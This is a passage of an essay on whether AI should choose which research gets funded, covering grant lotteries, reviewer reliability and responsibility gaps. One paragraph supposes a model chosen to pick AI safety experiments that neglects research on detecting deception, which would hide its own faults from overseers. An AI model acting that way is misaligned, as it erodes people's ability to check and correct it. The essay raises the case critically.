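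The relative size of the delay also depends on how long the rest of the research takes. If each round of experiments took six months, two weeks of committee time would add only about 8 per cent. King himself stresses that somebody has to test even brilliant ideas in a laboratory. But as automation makes testing quicker, waiting for people will take up more of the total time. King also believes that the world already has enough technology to solve many of its worst problems, and that countries don't share it. Choosing research faster would do little for people who cannot get existing treatments.

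### Senior scientists and safe ideas

Human selection may also be biased. In *Breaking the gatekeepers*, Mangalam (2025) argues that grant panels protect established researchers and cautious projects. Researchers under 40 received 43 per cent of the National Institutes of Health's main research grants in 1980, but 29 per cent in 2010. Reviewers tend to favour applicants from their own networks, and they give novel proposals lower scores than conventional ones of the same quality. Kary Mullis could not get the agency's support for an early proposal on the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA that later won him a Nobel Prize.

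Adrian Barnett, who studies how funders choose research, gives another example in DORA's *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (2025). One of the agency's schemes had enough money to fund six of its seven applications. It turned down the one from Katalin Karikó, who later won a Nobel Prize for her work on messenger RNA.

Mangalam thinks AI could judge proposals better than committees do. It could read them without seeing names or universities, and compare each one with the whole scientific literature to find unusual combinations of ideas. Engineers could correct any bias that an audit revealed, whereas committees rarely correct their biases even when they know about them. Mangalam suggests that reducing these biases could lower the average age at which scientists get their first major grant by five to seven years, but cites no trial to support that figure.

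An AI system trained on past funding decisions would probably learn the panels' preferences, as Mangalam admits. It might also struggle with ideas unlike anything in its training data. Mangalam's remedies include giving extra weight to under-represented applicants and adding a bonus for novelty. These could help, but somebody has to decide how large the bonus should be, which is a judgment about how much risk the public should take with its money.

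An applicant rejected by one biased panel can try another funder, whose reviewers have different prejudices. If every funder used the same AI model, she would get much the same answer from all of them. Mangalam wants several kinds of funding to exist side by side, but this would reduce the danger only if they did not all depend on one model.

Some cautious choices reflect priorities that people have set, not biases. King went without funding for many years after the financial crisis because British research councils turned to work that would help the economy soon. He clearly disapproves, but the councils were following such a priority, and an AI system that applied it faithfully would also have turned him down.

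Mangalam proposes automating only part of the process. AI screens the proposals, human reviewers who don't know the applicants' names assess the ones it flags, and a panel makes the final decision while AI points out inconsistencies in the scoring. This still delegates the decision on unflagged proposals to the AI, since no reviewer sees them.

### Relying on what nobody can check

Scientists constantly rely on work they cannot check. A biologist may use a colleague's statistical analysis without the training to repeat it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a widely accepted explanation of why this is reasonable. On this account, scientists trust colleagues who can take responsibility for their work, and they can use an instrument they don't understand if some trustworthy person understands it and answers for it. Koskinen argues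 that many AI systems do not fit this explanation, because nobody can fully grasp how they reach their results and the systems cannot take responsibility.

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies that nobody needs to understand the system. His example is AlphaFold2, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can reasonably use its predictions if trustworthy researchers have tested it well enough to show that it is reliable. On this view, the trust scientists still need is in the people who did the testing.

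Zakharova (2025) holds that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque to people if it works properly within the collective enterprise of science. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to each other too, and that how closely people inspect a process can depend on the resources inspection takes and the quality of the output. *Foundation models for research* (2025) recommends using "trust" only for people and their organisations, and "reliance" for AI, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

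Duede objects to treating AI as just another expert or instrument. People justify relying on instruments differently from relying on experts, and Duede argues that the justification for relying on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold2, reduces to neither kind. Relying on such systems may still be reasonable, but it follows from this argument that our existing trust in experts is not a sufficient reason to do so.

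The larger problem in applying Ortmann's argument to funding is how to do the testing. Researchers can compare AlphaFold2's predictions with measured protein shapes, but when a funder rejects a proposal, usually nobody does the research. Mangalam suggests funding a random sample of initially rejected proposals to see how they turn out.

DeBardeleben's imaginary laboratory could do this with the 9,960 materials that its agents discarded. Suppose it makes 60 of them, chosen at random, and all 60 fail. If 5 per cent of the discarded materials were good, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one good material about 95 per cent of the time. The laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty of the discarded materials is good. Its agents could still have discarded almost 500 good materials, and the laboratory would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

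Such a test is possible because everyone agrees on what the material has to do. It would not settle whether research on a rare, severe disease should come before research on a common, mild one. Ortmann's argument is about scientific findings, and it extends to choices of research only where people already agree on what counts as success.

### Drawing lots for grants

Some funders already delegate the choice between proposals to a lottery, which has no understanding of them. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, made an early case for a modified lottery, in which reviewers identify the best proposals and a random draw decides which of those get the money. They argued that panels cannot rank good proposals accurately enough to justify choosing between them any other way.

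Larue argues in *Funding Research Randomly* that reviewers are more likely to agree on which applications are poor than on which of the excellent ones is best. Review is worthwhile as long as it removes the poor ones. After that, reviewers have no shared reasons for ranking the rest, and if they continue, bias and accident decide the result. Larue also uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that a fair distribution satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery does not achieve this, but when nobody can tell whose claim is stronger, giving everyone an equal chance is fairer than pretending to know.

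In *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, Roumbanis (2024) would abolish the grant competition. Larue thinks that would go too far, because applicants would have little reason to write serious proposals without any review.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand started using a lottery in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Barnett's list also includes the Volkswagen Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund, the British Academy and Wellcome. In New Zealand's scheme, reviewers judge whether each proposal could be transformative and whether it is exploratory but viable. A proposal goes into the draw if a majority of reviewers answer yes to both. In a survey, 63 per cent of applicants favoured this method, provided reviewers had first removed ineligible applications and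 the rest were of roughly equal merit.

Many funders divide proposals into three groups, funding the top group, rejecting the bottom one and drawing lots in between. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) shows that under this rule, a small change in one review can greatly change an applicant's chance of funding. Suppose eight proposals compete for two awards. The best one wins outright, and two others tie for second place, so each has a one in two chance of the remaining award. A single reviewer then raises the score of a fourth proposal by one point, and it joins the tie. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, while the chances of the other two fall to one in three. In real data from two computer science conferences and the Swiss funder, a one-point change in one review could alter an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage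 points.

Goldberg and colleagues would instead make the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant

The funder treats any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1, and sets the constant so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In their example, with a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, a proposal that scores 0.4 has a 20 per cent chance of funding and one that scores 0.7 has an 80 per cent chance. Proposals that score 0.3 or below are always rejected, and those that score 0.8 or above are always funded. A steeper slope makes the process more like an ordinary ranking, and a flatter one makes it more like a pure lottery. Choosing the slope means deciding how far to trust small differences between scores. A funder can give reasons for that decision, though not for individual results of the draw.

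### What changed when funders used chance

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the lottery selects from the roughly 60 per cent that do. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. After the change, the share of applications from researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent.

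Asian and British Asian applicants' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications in both periods, so most of the increase seems to have come from a change in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, used the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and also found a disproportionate rise in applicants from this group. People may apply more readily when they think the process is fair. But the Academy also wanted to reduce its assessors' workload, and the extra applications probably took up some of the time assessors saved by not ranking.

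The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another British funder, puts proposals into bands and draws lots among those just below the top band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the draw had only a small effect on bias, often not statistically significant. A draw cannot undo any bias in the earlier banding. In simulations, even a lottery among all fundable proposals had little potential to narrow the gaps between groups. White applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of other applicants, but this was partly luck, and a more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12.

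A German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest, each no longer than 1,500 characters. It drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones and invited those applicants to write full proposals, from which reviewers chose 152 projects to fund. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, report that women won 47 per cent of the awards that year, compared with 38 per cent in 2022. However, the 2022 round was first-come, first-served, which may itself have disadvantaged people with less free time, so the comparison does not show how the lottery would do against an ordinary competition.

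Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 lottery-first round cost €4.2 million in working time, while asking for full proposals from the start would have cost €13.1 million, or 26 per cent of the €50 million available. This form of the cost argument does not assume that AI makes better choices. Among applicants, 50 per cent preferred the lottery-first system and 48 per cent the conventional one. Only about a third thought the lottery was fairer.

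Critics worry that a lottery will miss brilliant ideas. In Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025), Sören Krach concedes that this can happen when a funder draws 500 ideas out of 5,000, and Finn Luebber replies that hardly any data show another system doing better. Wang (2026) has since provided some such data in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Among papers rejected by a computer science conference, picking those with the highest average review scores found more highly cited work than drawing lots. Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, while most funders draw only from proposals that have passed a threshold, so they probably lose less by using a lottery. But reviewers' scores evidently contain some information that a lottery ignores.

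### How an AI ranking differs from a lottery

A lottery provides no reasons for its results, but a funder that uses one is still accountable for that choice. The British Academy set the threshold, decided to use chance, published the results and asked independent academics to help analyse them. An applicant who thinks the method is foolish can complain to the Academy. The German foundation turned away 5,292 eligible ideas in one round without anybody judging their merit. If the foundation can answer for that, a defender of delegation may reasonably ask why a funder could not answer for an AI ranking, which would at least be based on the content of the proposals.

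Unlike the owner of an AI ranking, the owner of a lottery knows exactly what she is adopting. She can state the whole rule in a few sentences and calculate each applicant's chance. The owner of an AI ranking can know how well it did in tests, but she may not be able to predict which kinds of project it will mark down next year, so she accepts responsibility for a rule she only partly knows.

The mistakes of an AI ranking also fall more unevenly than those of a lottery. In its 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards, and 19 per cent of applications succeeded. If 60 per cent again passed the threshold, each of those applications had roughly a one in three chance. Someone who passed every year for five years would have an 87 per cent chance of winning at least once. If an AI ranking consistently put her just below the line, she would never win. If the cause was an error about her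 field, the same error would affect everyone else in it, and the whole line of research might die out.

Applicants can also tailor their proposals to what they think an AI system will score highly, which would be pointless with a lottery.

The most important difference is that Larue's case for a lottery applies once reviewers have run out of reasons to prefer one proposal to another, while an AI ranking is useful only if there are still reasons to find. A draw does not assess proposals, so an applicant who loses one has no cause to ask what was wrong with hers. If an AI system ranks her 412th, she can fairly ask why, and telling her "we adopted the system and it works well on average" does not answer her question.

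Grant lotteries show that people can be accountable for a rule without making each choice, but they don't show that adopting a rule is always enough. The owner of an AI ranking would also need to test it for systematic mistakes, give rejected applicants reasons and have someone hear appeals. A funder could combine the two methods by using AI to sort proposals into bands and drawing lots in the middle band. This would keep some of the information that a lottery discards, and give applicants near the funding line a chance even if the system had slightly misjudged them. It would not help applicants whom the system had wrongly put in the bottom band, a problem NERC found with human panels.

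### Permission that the public can withdraw

Elected governments often hand decisions to expert bodies. A parliament may set the research budget and leave the grants to an agency, much as it leaves interest rates to a central bank. Most voters could not follow the central bank's reasoning and did not choose its governor, but they can elect a government that changes the arrangement. If the public can hand decisions to such a body, it is unclear why it could not hand some to a machine. This argument also avoids the objection that an accurate prediction of an election is not a vote, because the machine's authority would come from the people who appointed it, not from how well it predicted their wishes.

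An agency's director, however, can appear before a parliamentary committee, defend a decision and lose the job, which a machine cannot do in any meaningful way. The natural reply is to keep the agency and let it run the machine. Its director would then answer for the system as she now answers for her panels. Parliament would have authorised a new way of working and would still have someone to question.

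A harder problem is that the public might not be able to take the decision back. After ten years of automated selection, the agency might have no programme officers who knew how to judge a proposal. Parliament could then withdraw its permission but have no other way to spend the money well. A time limit would help, since somebody would have to make the case for the system again when the permission expired. The British Academy began its lottery as a three-year trial and has extended it to 2028. An agency could also let human panels allocate a tenth of its budget, which would preserve their skills and provide something to compare the machine with.

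Permission to delegate the choice to one AI system should not automatically cover its successor. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the new one may favour different research even though nobody voted for a change. A central bank's staff also changes, but usually a few people at a time, and the public can find out who they are.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give such power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he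 favoured surrendering human free will "absurd". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Choosing a drug candidate is closer to completing a task, while deciding which diseases a country studies is closer to governing.

A company would find it especially hard to withdraw a model's permission to choose research if that research concerned AI safety. The company might let the model decide which safety experiments to run because it could take account of earlier results better than any manager could. But people would use those experiments to judge whether to keep trusting models like it. If the model neglected research on detecting deception, even by mistake, its own faults would become harder to find, and the company would have less reason to take the decision back. The company could still let the model choose experiments within a programme,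 while people decided which dangers to investigate and paid outsiders to investigate some of them independently.

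## Whether delegation leaves no one responsible

People who would let AI choose research usually expect whoever adopted the system to answer for its choices. Some philosophers doubt this is fair. An official who adopts a system that has learned its own way of judging proposals cannot predict which ones it will reject, and we do not normally hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor prevent. If that excuses the official, and the machine cannot be responsible either, then no one is responsible for the choice, which is called a responsibility gap.

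### An elevator that learns

The argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that go on learning while people use them. It has six steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody has control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer decides how it works, and the operating manual passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.
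3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it does.
4. People often cannot make up for this by supervising the machine, because it is too fast, knows more than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
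6. People will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have foreseen this particular wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias does not regard them as faults in the product.

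The third step needs updating for a ranking system built on a language model, which may learn little or nothing while in use. But nobody hand-wrote its rules for judging proposals, and its developers still cannot predict how it will score a particular proposal.

The fourth step is much weaker in research funding, because a funder can usually take another month to decide, while an elevator has to move within seconds. Matthias also points out that if an expert had to check every diagnosis made by a machine for detecting lung cancer in rural areas, this would defeat the machine's purpose, since it is meant for places without experts. A funding agency has experts or can hire them. If it saves money by no longer using them, somebody has decided to give up control, and people can ask that person why.

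Matthias considers the objection that an operator knows how often the machine goes wrong. He replies that even if 97 per cent of elevators run almost perfectly, errors can still happen, so the success rate does not show who is responsible for one. That seems right about a single error. But an official who adopts a ranking system knowing that it rejects one in ten good proposals has accepted those rejections as a group, and can be responsible for accepting them without being responsible for any particular one.

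### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who could be tried instead.

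Sparrow rules out the programmers unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. And the more a system learns from its own experience, the less its programmers can foresee what it will do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a more natural choice, since armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this works only if the weapon, like a shell, doesn't choose its own targets. If it does, the officer takes the blame for a decision she did not control. He argues that the machine itself cannot be responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

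He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Someone must be responsible for deaths in war, as a minimal form of respect for the people killed, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

Suppose a medical research fund has £40 million, enough for only one serious programme. It can study a disease that kills about 200 children a year or one that leaves 60,000 adults in constant pain. The fund has agreed to follow an AI model, and the model chooses the pain programme. The developer points out that it warned in the documentation that the model was less reliable on rare diseases. The programme officer who runs the model says the fund bought it to judge better than she does, so it would be odd to treat its judgment as hers. The model has nothing to lose through punishment, and the other ways of making a machine responsible are at best untested.

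The argument by elimination is less convincing for research funding than for war. Refusing to fund research is not killing, so it is less clear that respect requires a responsible person for every refusal. Sparrow's comparison with grown children also fits badly, because a model that runs on the fund's own servers, and that the fund can inspect, overrule or switch off, is still under the fund's control, much as a young child is under a parent's. In the article on AI authorship, Pennock and two co-authors describe a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is responsible because the parent had a duty to watch.

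Sparrow has a better comparison in child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Yet people blame commanders for sending children into battle, whatever the children then do. An official can likewise be responsible for putting a model in charge of a decision it was unfit to make. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. A fund has a similar hierarchy, so its board could answer for the decision to follow the model, and the programme officer for how she ran it.

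### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can weaken three kinds of responsibility besides blame, and that a remedy for one may not help the others.

A *culpability gap* opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose the model marks down proposals from hospitals that keep their records in an unusual format. The developer had no such records to test it on, and the officer made every check the guidelines required. Some good proposals then lose out, even though no one was careless.

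The *moral accountability gap* concerns the ordinary questions people ask each other about their reasons, often without meaning to blame anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. Similarly, a rejected applicant might meet a fund's programme officer at a conference and ask what was wrong with the proposal, and the officer could truthfully say only that the system gave it a score of 61.

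Public officials also have to explain their decisions to bodies such as parliaments. Automation can create a *public accountability gap* by moving discretion from officials who deal with the public to software engineers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. If a parliamentary committee asks why spending on dementia research has halved, the agency may refer the committee to the contractor, which may reply that the scoring formula is a trade secret.

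The *active responsibility gap* comes before any harm. It arises when people who build or use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or know it but lack the skill or motivation to act. For example, engineers who build a ranking model may think their job is to predict which papers other scientists will cite, and may not realise that they are also affecting which diseases get studied.

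Publishing the formula would help the committee but might not help the applicant with 61 points, because a public formula can still be too complicated to explain. Naming someone to blame would help neither of them. Punishing the engineers years later would be a slow way to teach them what their work affects, which they need to know before they finish it.

### When several people are partly to blame

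The problem of many hands, which Bovens describes in large organisations, is older than learning machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

This problem calls for different remedies from the responsibility gap, though people often confuse the two. Suppose an analyst at the fund trained the model on data that left out most trials in children. The officer noticed that the scores for childhood diseases looked low and didn't ask why. The board, in a hurry, cut the time for objections from a month to three days. Each of them is partly responsible. The difficulty is finding out what each did and how much it mattered, and better records would help with that.

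In a true responsibility gap, even perfect records would not help an investigator find someone responsible. The investigator could watch every meeting and read every line of code, and would still find that the analyst, the officer and the board had all acted reasonably, because the wrong choice came from something in the model that none of them could have known about.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that AI worsens the problem of many hands, because data pass through many organisations and pick up small errors on the way. I suspect most failures in automated research funding will be of this kind. People still choose the data, the goal, the tests and the cut-off, and they can be careless with any of these. They would all benefit from calling a failure a responsibility gap, so a funder should have to show that nobody was at fault before anyone accepts that description.

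### AI agents in science

In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) raise the same worry about agents that review literature, form hypotheses and run experiments. They compare scientists who rely too much on these agents to people who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance. The machine cannot be accountable because it is not a moral agent. But scientists who lacked training, did not know the system's limits, or received results too complicated for people to follow would not be fully responsible either. The consequences could spread well beyond science if, for example, a government based public health policy on faulty results.

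Hosseini and colleagues describe cases where no one bears *full* responsibility, a weaker claim than Matthias's. A scientist who used an agent without learning its limits has some responsibility for that, and so does the university that never trained her. Only the last excuse they list, that nobody could have understood the result, comes close to a true responsibility gap.

They also expect the problem to grow. As agents take over routine work, junior researchers may never learn the skills needed to check it, and there will be fewer people to report misconduct. They mainly suggest that scientists decide which tasks not to automate fully. They think funding decisions might be among these, because of their effects on science and society.

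For work that agents do carry out, they propose that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for its integrity. This would help with errors that a trained person can find, but if the results are too complicated for anyone to check, the guarantor is in the same position as the scientists they wanted to excuse. Pennock's article, which Hosseini and Resnik co-wrote, deals better with a similar case, in which an agent does nearly all the work on a paper and there may be no human who deserves to be its author. The article proposes preventing this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. A funder could likewise decline to use a model in any way that would leave no one able to answer for the result.

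### If nobody was at fault

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies to this argument by whether they deny that there is a gap, accept it without much concern, or think it is a real worry. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that there is a gap. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard's reasoning is a dilemma. If people can trace what the machine did to a human, that human is responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody ought to be blamed, and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

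Suppose that eight years after the fund chose the pain programme, a foreign foundation pays for the childhood programme and it leads to a cure. If the fund had paid for it at the start, the cure might have come eight years sooner and about 1,600 children might have lived. Their parents ask who is responsible. On Tigard's view, the board is responsible if it ignored the warning about rare diseases. If everyone took proper care, the parents have suffered a terrible misfortune, but no one has wronged them.

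This is a good reply to parents who want somebody punished, but less good if they want an explanation, which they can reasonably ask for even when nobody did anything wrong. They can also complain that before the fund adopted the model, a committee would have made the decision, and they could have questioned its members. Danaher makes the same comparison when he defines a gap as a case where people could once find a responsible agent and no longer can. Tigard's dilemma does not remove that loss, because the fund, unlike an earthquake, could have been arranged differently.

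Proving that everyone took proper care is also hard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but that this is still disputed for AI. For example, nobody has settled how much testing a model needs before it may choose which of two diseases to research.

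### Choosing to answer for it

Maximilian Kiener (2025) grants, at least for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps exist, and argues that people can narrow them by choosing to take responsibility. He thinks taking responsibility can work like a promise, which creates a new duty just because somebody makes it.

Accepting blame in advance does not make a person blameworthy, because blame implies fault and accepting blame does not create a fault. Kiener raises this objection against philosophers who propose that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. A person can instead take on answerability, which for Kiener is a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps also to apologise, to see how the people harmed are doing, and to prevent it from happening again. People who have been harmed have an interest in being *owed* these things, because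 it shows that others see what happened to them as more than an insurance claim. Only someone involved in developing or using the system can take on this duty, since an apology from a stranger would mean little.

The fund's director could tell the parents that she answers for the decision. She might meet them every year and promise to reopen the question if the evidence changed. This would matter a good deal to some of them, and she could do it without pretending she had been careless. She might not do it voluntarily, but Kiener suggests that institutions could make answerability a condition of certain jobs.

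The director may have a duty to explain the decision without being able to. If she does not know why the model selected the pain programme, she can explain little beyond why the fund adopted the model, and an applicant with 61 points would be no better off. If she took responsibility only afterwards, she may never have had the power to reject the model's selection, in which case she would not have fully owned the decision. Kiener allows people to take responsibility before or after the harm. Taking it beforehand is much more useful for a research fund, because the director can still insist on records she understands and on the right to refuse.

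### Tragic choices

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. The argument starts from *tragic choices*, in which two moral claims conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still owes something to the other. Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing such choices to conflicts between wishes rather than between beliefs. If you want both to go to Aruba and to spend the summer in New York, going to Aruba doesn't end your wish to be in New York, whereas a mistaken belief about the date of your wedding disappears once you learn you were wrong. Tragic choices likewise leave a regret that reasoning can't remove.

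Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comfortable but false. They can make the choice and bear the guilt, and perhaps blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate it, which moves the distress to somebody else, as Facebook does when it pays moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine can take over the choice without suffering. But the burden disappears only if people don't then look for a human to hold responsible, so Danaher thinks they should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open.

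The choice between the two diseases fits this description well, and dividing money among medical technologies is one of Danaher's own examples. Whichever programme the board funds, some people with a strong claim to help will go without it. It would be cruel to treat the board as villains for not having saved everyone.

But the board would first have to know that the choice was tragic. If the childhood programme rested on a discredited theory, the choice would be easy. To find out, somebody has to study and compare both programmes, which is most of the work of choosing. Danaher does say that institutions should openly discuss whether a case is really tragic before they delegate it, and that they should use only reliable systems that take account of the competing values. These conditions are sensible, but a fund that met them would have several people able to answer for the decision.

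Danaher considers the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that a hospital's managers keep all their responsibility when they let a machine allocate the budget, since they chose to use it. Danaher replies that delegation can really distance people from a result. For example, two farmers who disagree about a field may go to an arbitrator so that the arbitrator's decision replaces their own. However, both farmers agreed to the arbitration, while the sick children's parents never agreed to the model and may not have known that the fund was using it.

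The burden Danaher wants to lift is also lighter for funders than for moderators who look at horrific material all day. Regret can be useful too, because a board member still troubled by the children's programme may look for a cheaper version of it next year, while a model will do this only if somebody tells it to. Danaher has shown that tragic choices are a bad occasion for blame, but people can stop blaming the board and still expect it to explain its decision.

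### A discovery nobody makes

Matthias and Sparrow both start from an event that makes people look for someone responsible, such as an executive missing a meeting or a bomb falling on soldiers who have surrendered. The foreign cure gave the parents such an event, but that was unusual. Usually, when a fund turns down a programme, nobody else carries it out, so no event prompts people to ask who was responsible.

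Suppose the childhood programme had a 10 per cent chance of finding a cure, and that a cure would save 200 children a year for twenty years, or 4,000 in all. Turning it down would then lose an expected 400 lives. There is a 90 per cent chance that the programme would have failed and that rejecting it loses no lives. Otherwise, 4,000 children die of a disease the programme would have cured, and their parents believe it was incurable. Most of those children were not yet born when the fund decided, so even a perfectly informed critic could not have named them at the time.

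The usual argument about a responsibility gap applies to the research a model supports and hardly at all to the much larger amount it rejects. Hosseini and colleagues mention AI agents that might help design dangerous pathogens. If a fund's model selected such a project and it caused an outbreak, there would be victims, an inquiry and plenty of blame. Someone who worries only about blame will therefore want a model that is too cautious.

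This weakens the gap argument in one respect, because delegation cannot remove much blame for missed discoveries if people hardly ever blamed anyone for them. The rejection of Katalin Karikó's application is embarrassing only because she found a way to continue and won a Nobel Prize. A human board that rejected the childhood programme would have been just as safe from criticism as the model.

But it makes answerability in advance more important. If no event will prompt questions later, the best time to ask them is before the fund commits the money. A named member of the board could publish the reasons for preferring the pain programme, an estimate of what the fund is giving up, the model's known weaknesses, and the evidence that would change the decision. Patients and scientists could then object before the fund spends the £40 million. The board could also commit to reconsidering the childhood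 disease in three years, which would give people an occasion to ask what the rejected programme would have found, even though the review could not reveal it.

Matthias's argument is compatible with requiring someone to answer for the decision. It would be unfair to hold a board member responsible for an outcome that no one could have predicted, but it is fair to ask her what she knew when she decided to follow the model. Danaher's proposal conflicts with this requirement, because he wants to relieve people of the expectation that they will take responsibility for a tragic choice beforehand, as well as of blame afterwards. A fund can manage without much blame, but if it also drops that expectation, no one will have to listen to the parents of the sick children at any point.

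This is practical for one large decision, but a funder cannot publish a case for each of 2,700 refusals. It could instead publish figures for the rule as a whole. If it estimates that 2 per cent of the rejected proposals would have led to something valuable, it is giving up about 54 such projects a year, and the rule's owner can say why that is acceptable and which fields are likely to lose most. Scientists in those fields could challenge the estimate before the next round, though none would know whether their own proposal was one of the 54.

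## Whether AI chooses research better than people do

A funder that rejects 2,700 proposals may be giving up 54 valuable projects or 500, and it has no good way to find out which, whether a human panel or a machine made the choices. This matters because the case for delegating to AI is much stronger if AI picks at least as well as people do. Researchers have measured how consistently people judge proposals and, in a few cases, how often AI agrees with them, but hardly anyone has measured whether people or AI pick research that turns out better.

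### How far reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the application.

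Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. It ranges from 0, when scores are unrelated to which proposal is being reviewed, to 1, when reviewers agree perfectly. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports a value of 0 for this experiment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

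This result is weaker evidence against peer review than it sounds, because the NIH had funded all of these proposals, some at once and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can easily tell strong proposals from weak ones may still disagree about how to rank the strong ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* makes the same point about earlier research. Seven studies had reported correlations between 0 and 0.5 for the combined scores of several reviewers, but some of those studies covered only the best applications. Analyses of the full range of applications found correlations of at least 0.6.

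The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, by an amount that a standard formula predicts:

reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers. The Norwegian funders averaged three to five reviewers per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, the most consistent funder would need eight reviewers and the least consistent would need fourteen.

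Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Correcting for each reviewer's general strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than others, perhaps because they noticed difficulties that informed people disagree about.

Proposals for telescope time are no easier to judge. At ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, two reviewers who compared the same pair of proposals ranked them in the same order about 56 per cent of the time (*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, 2026), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

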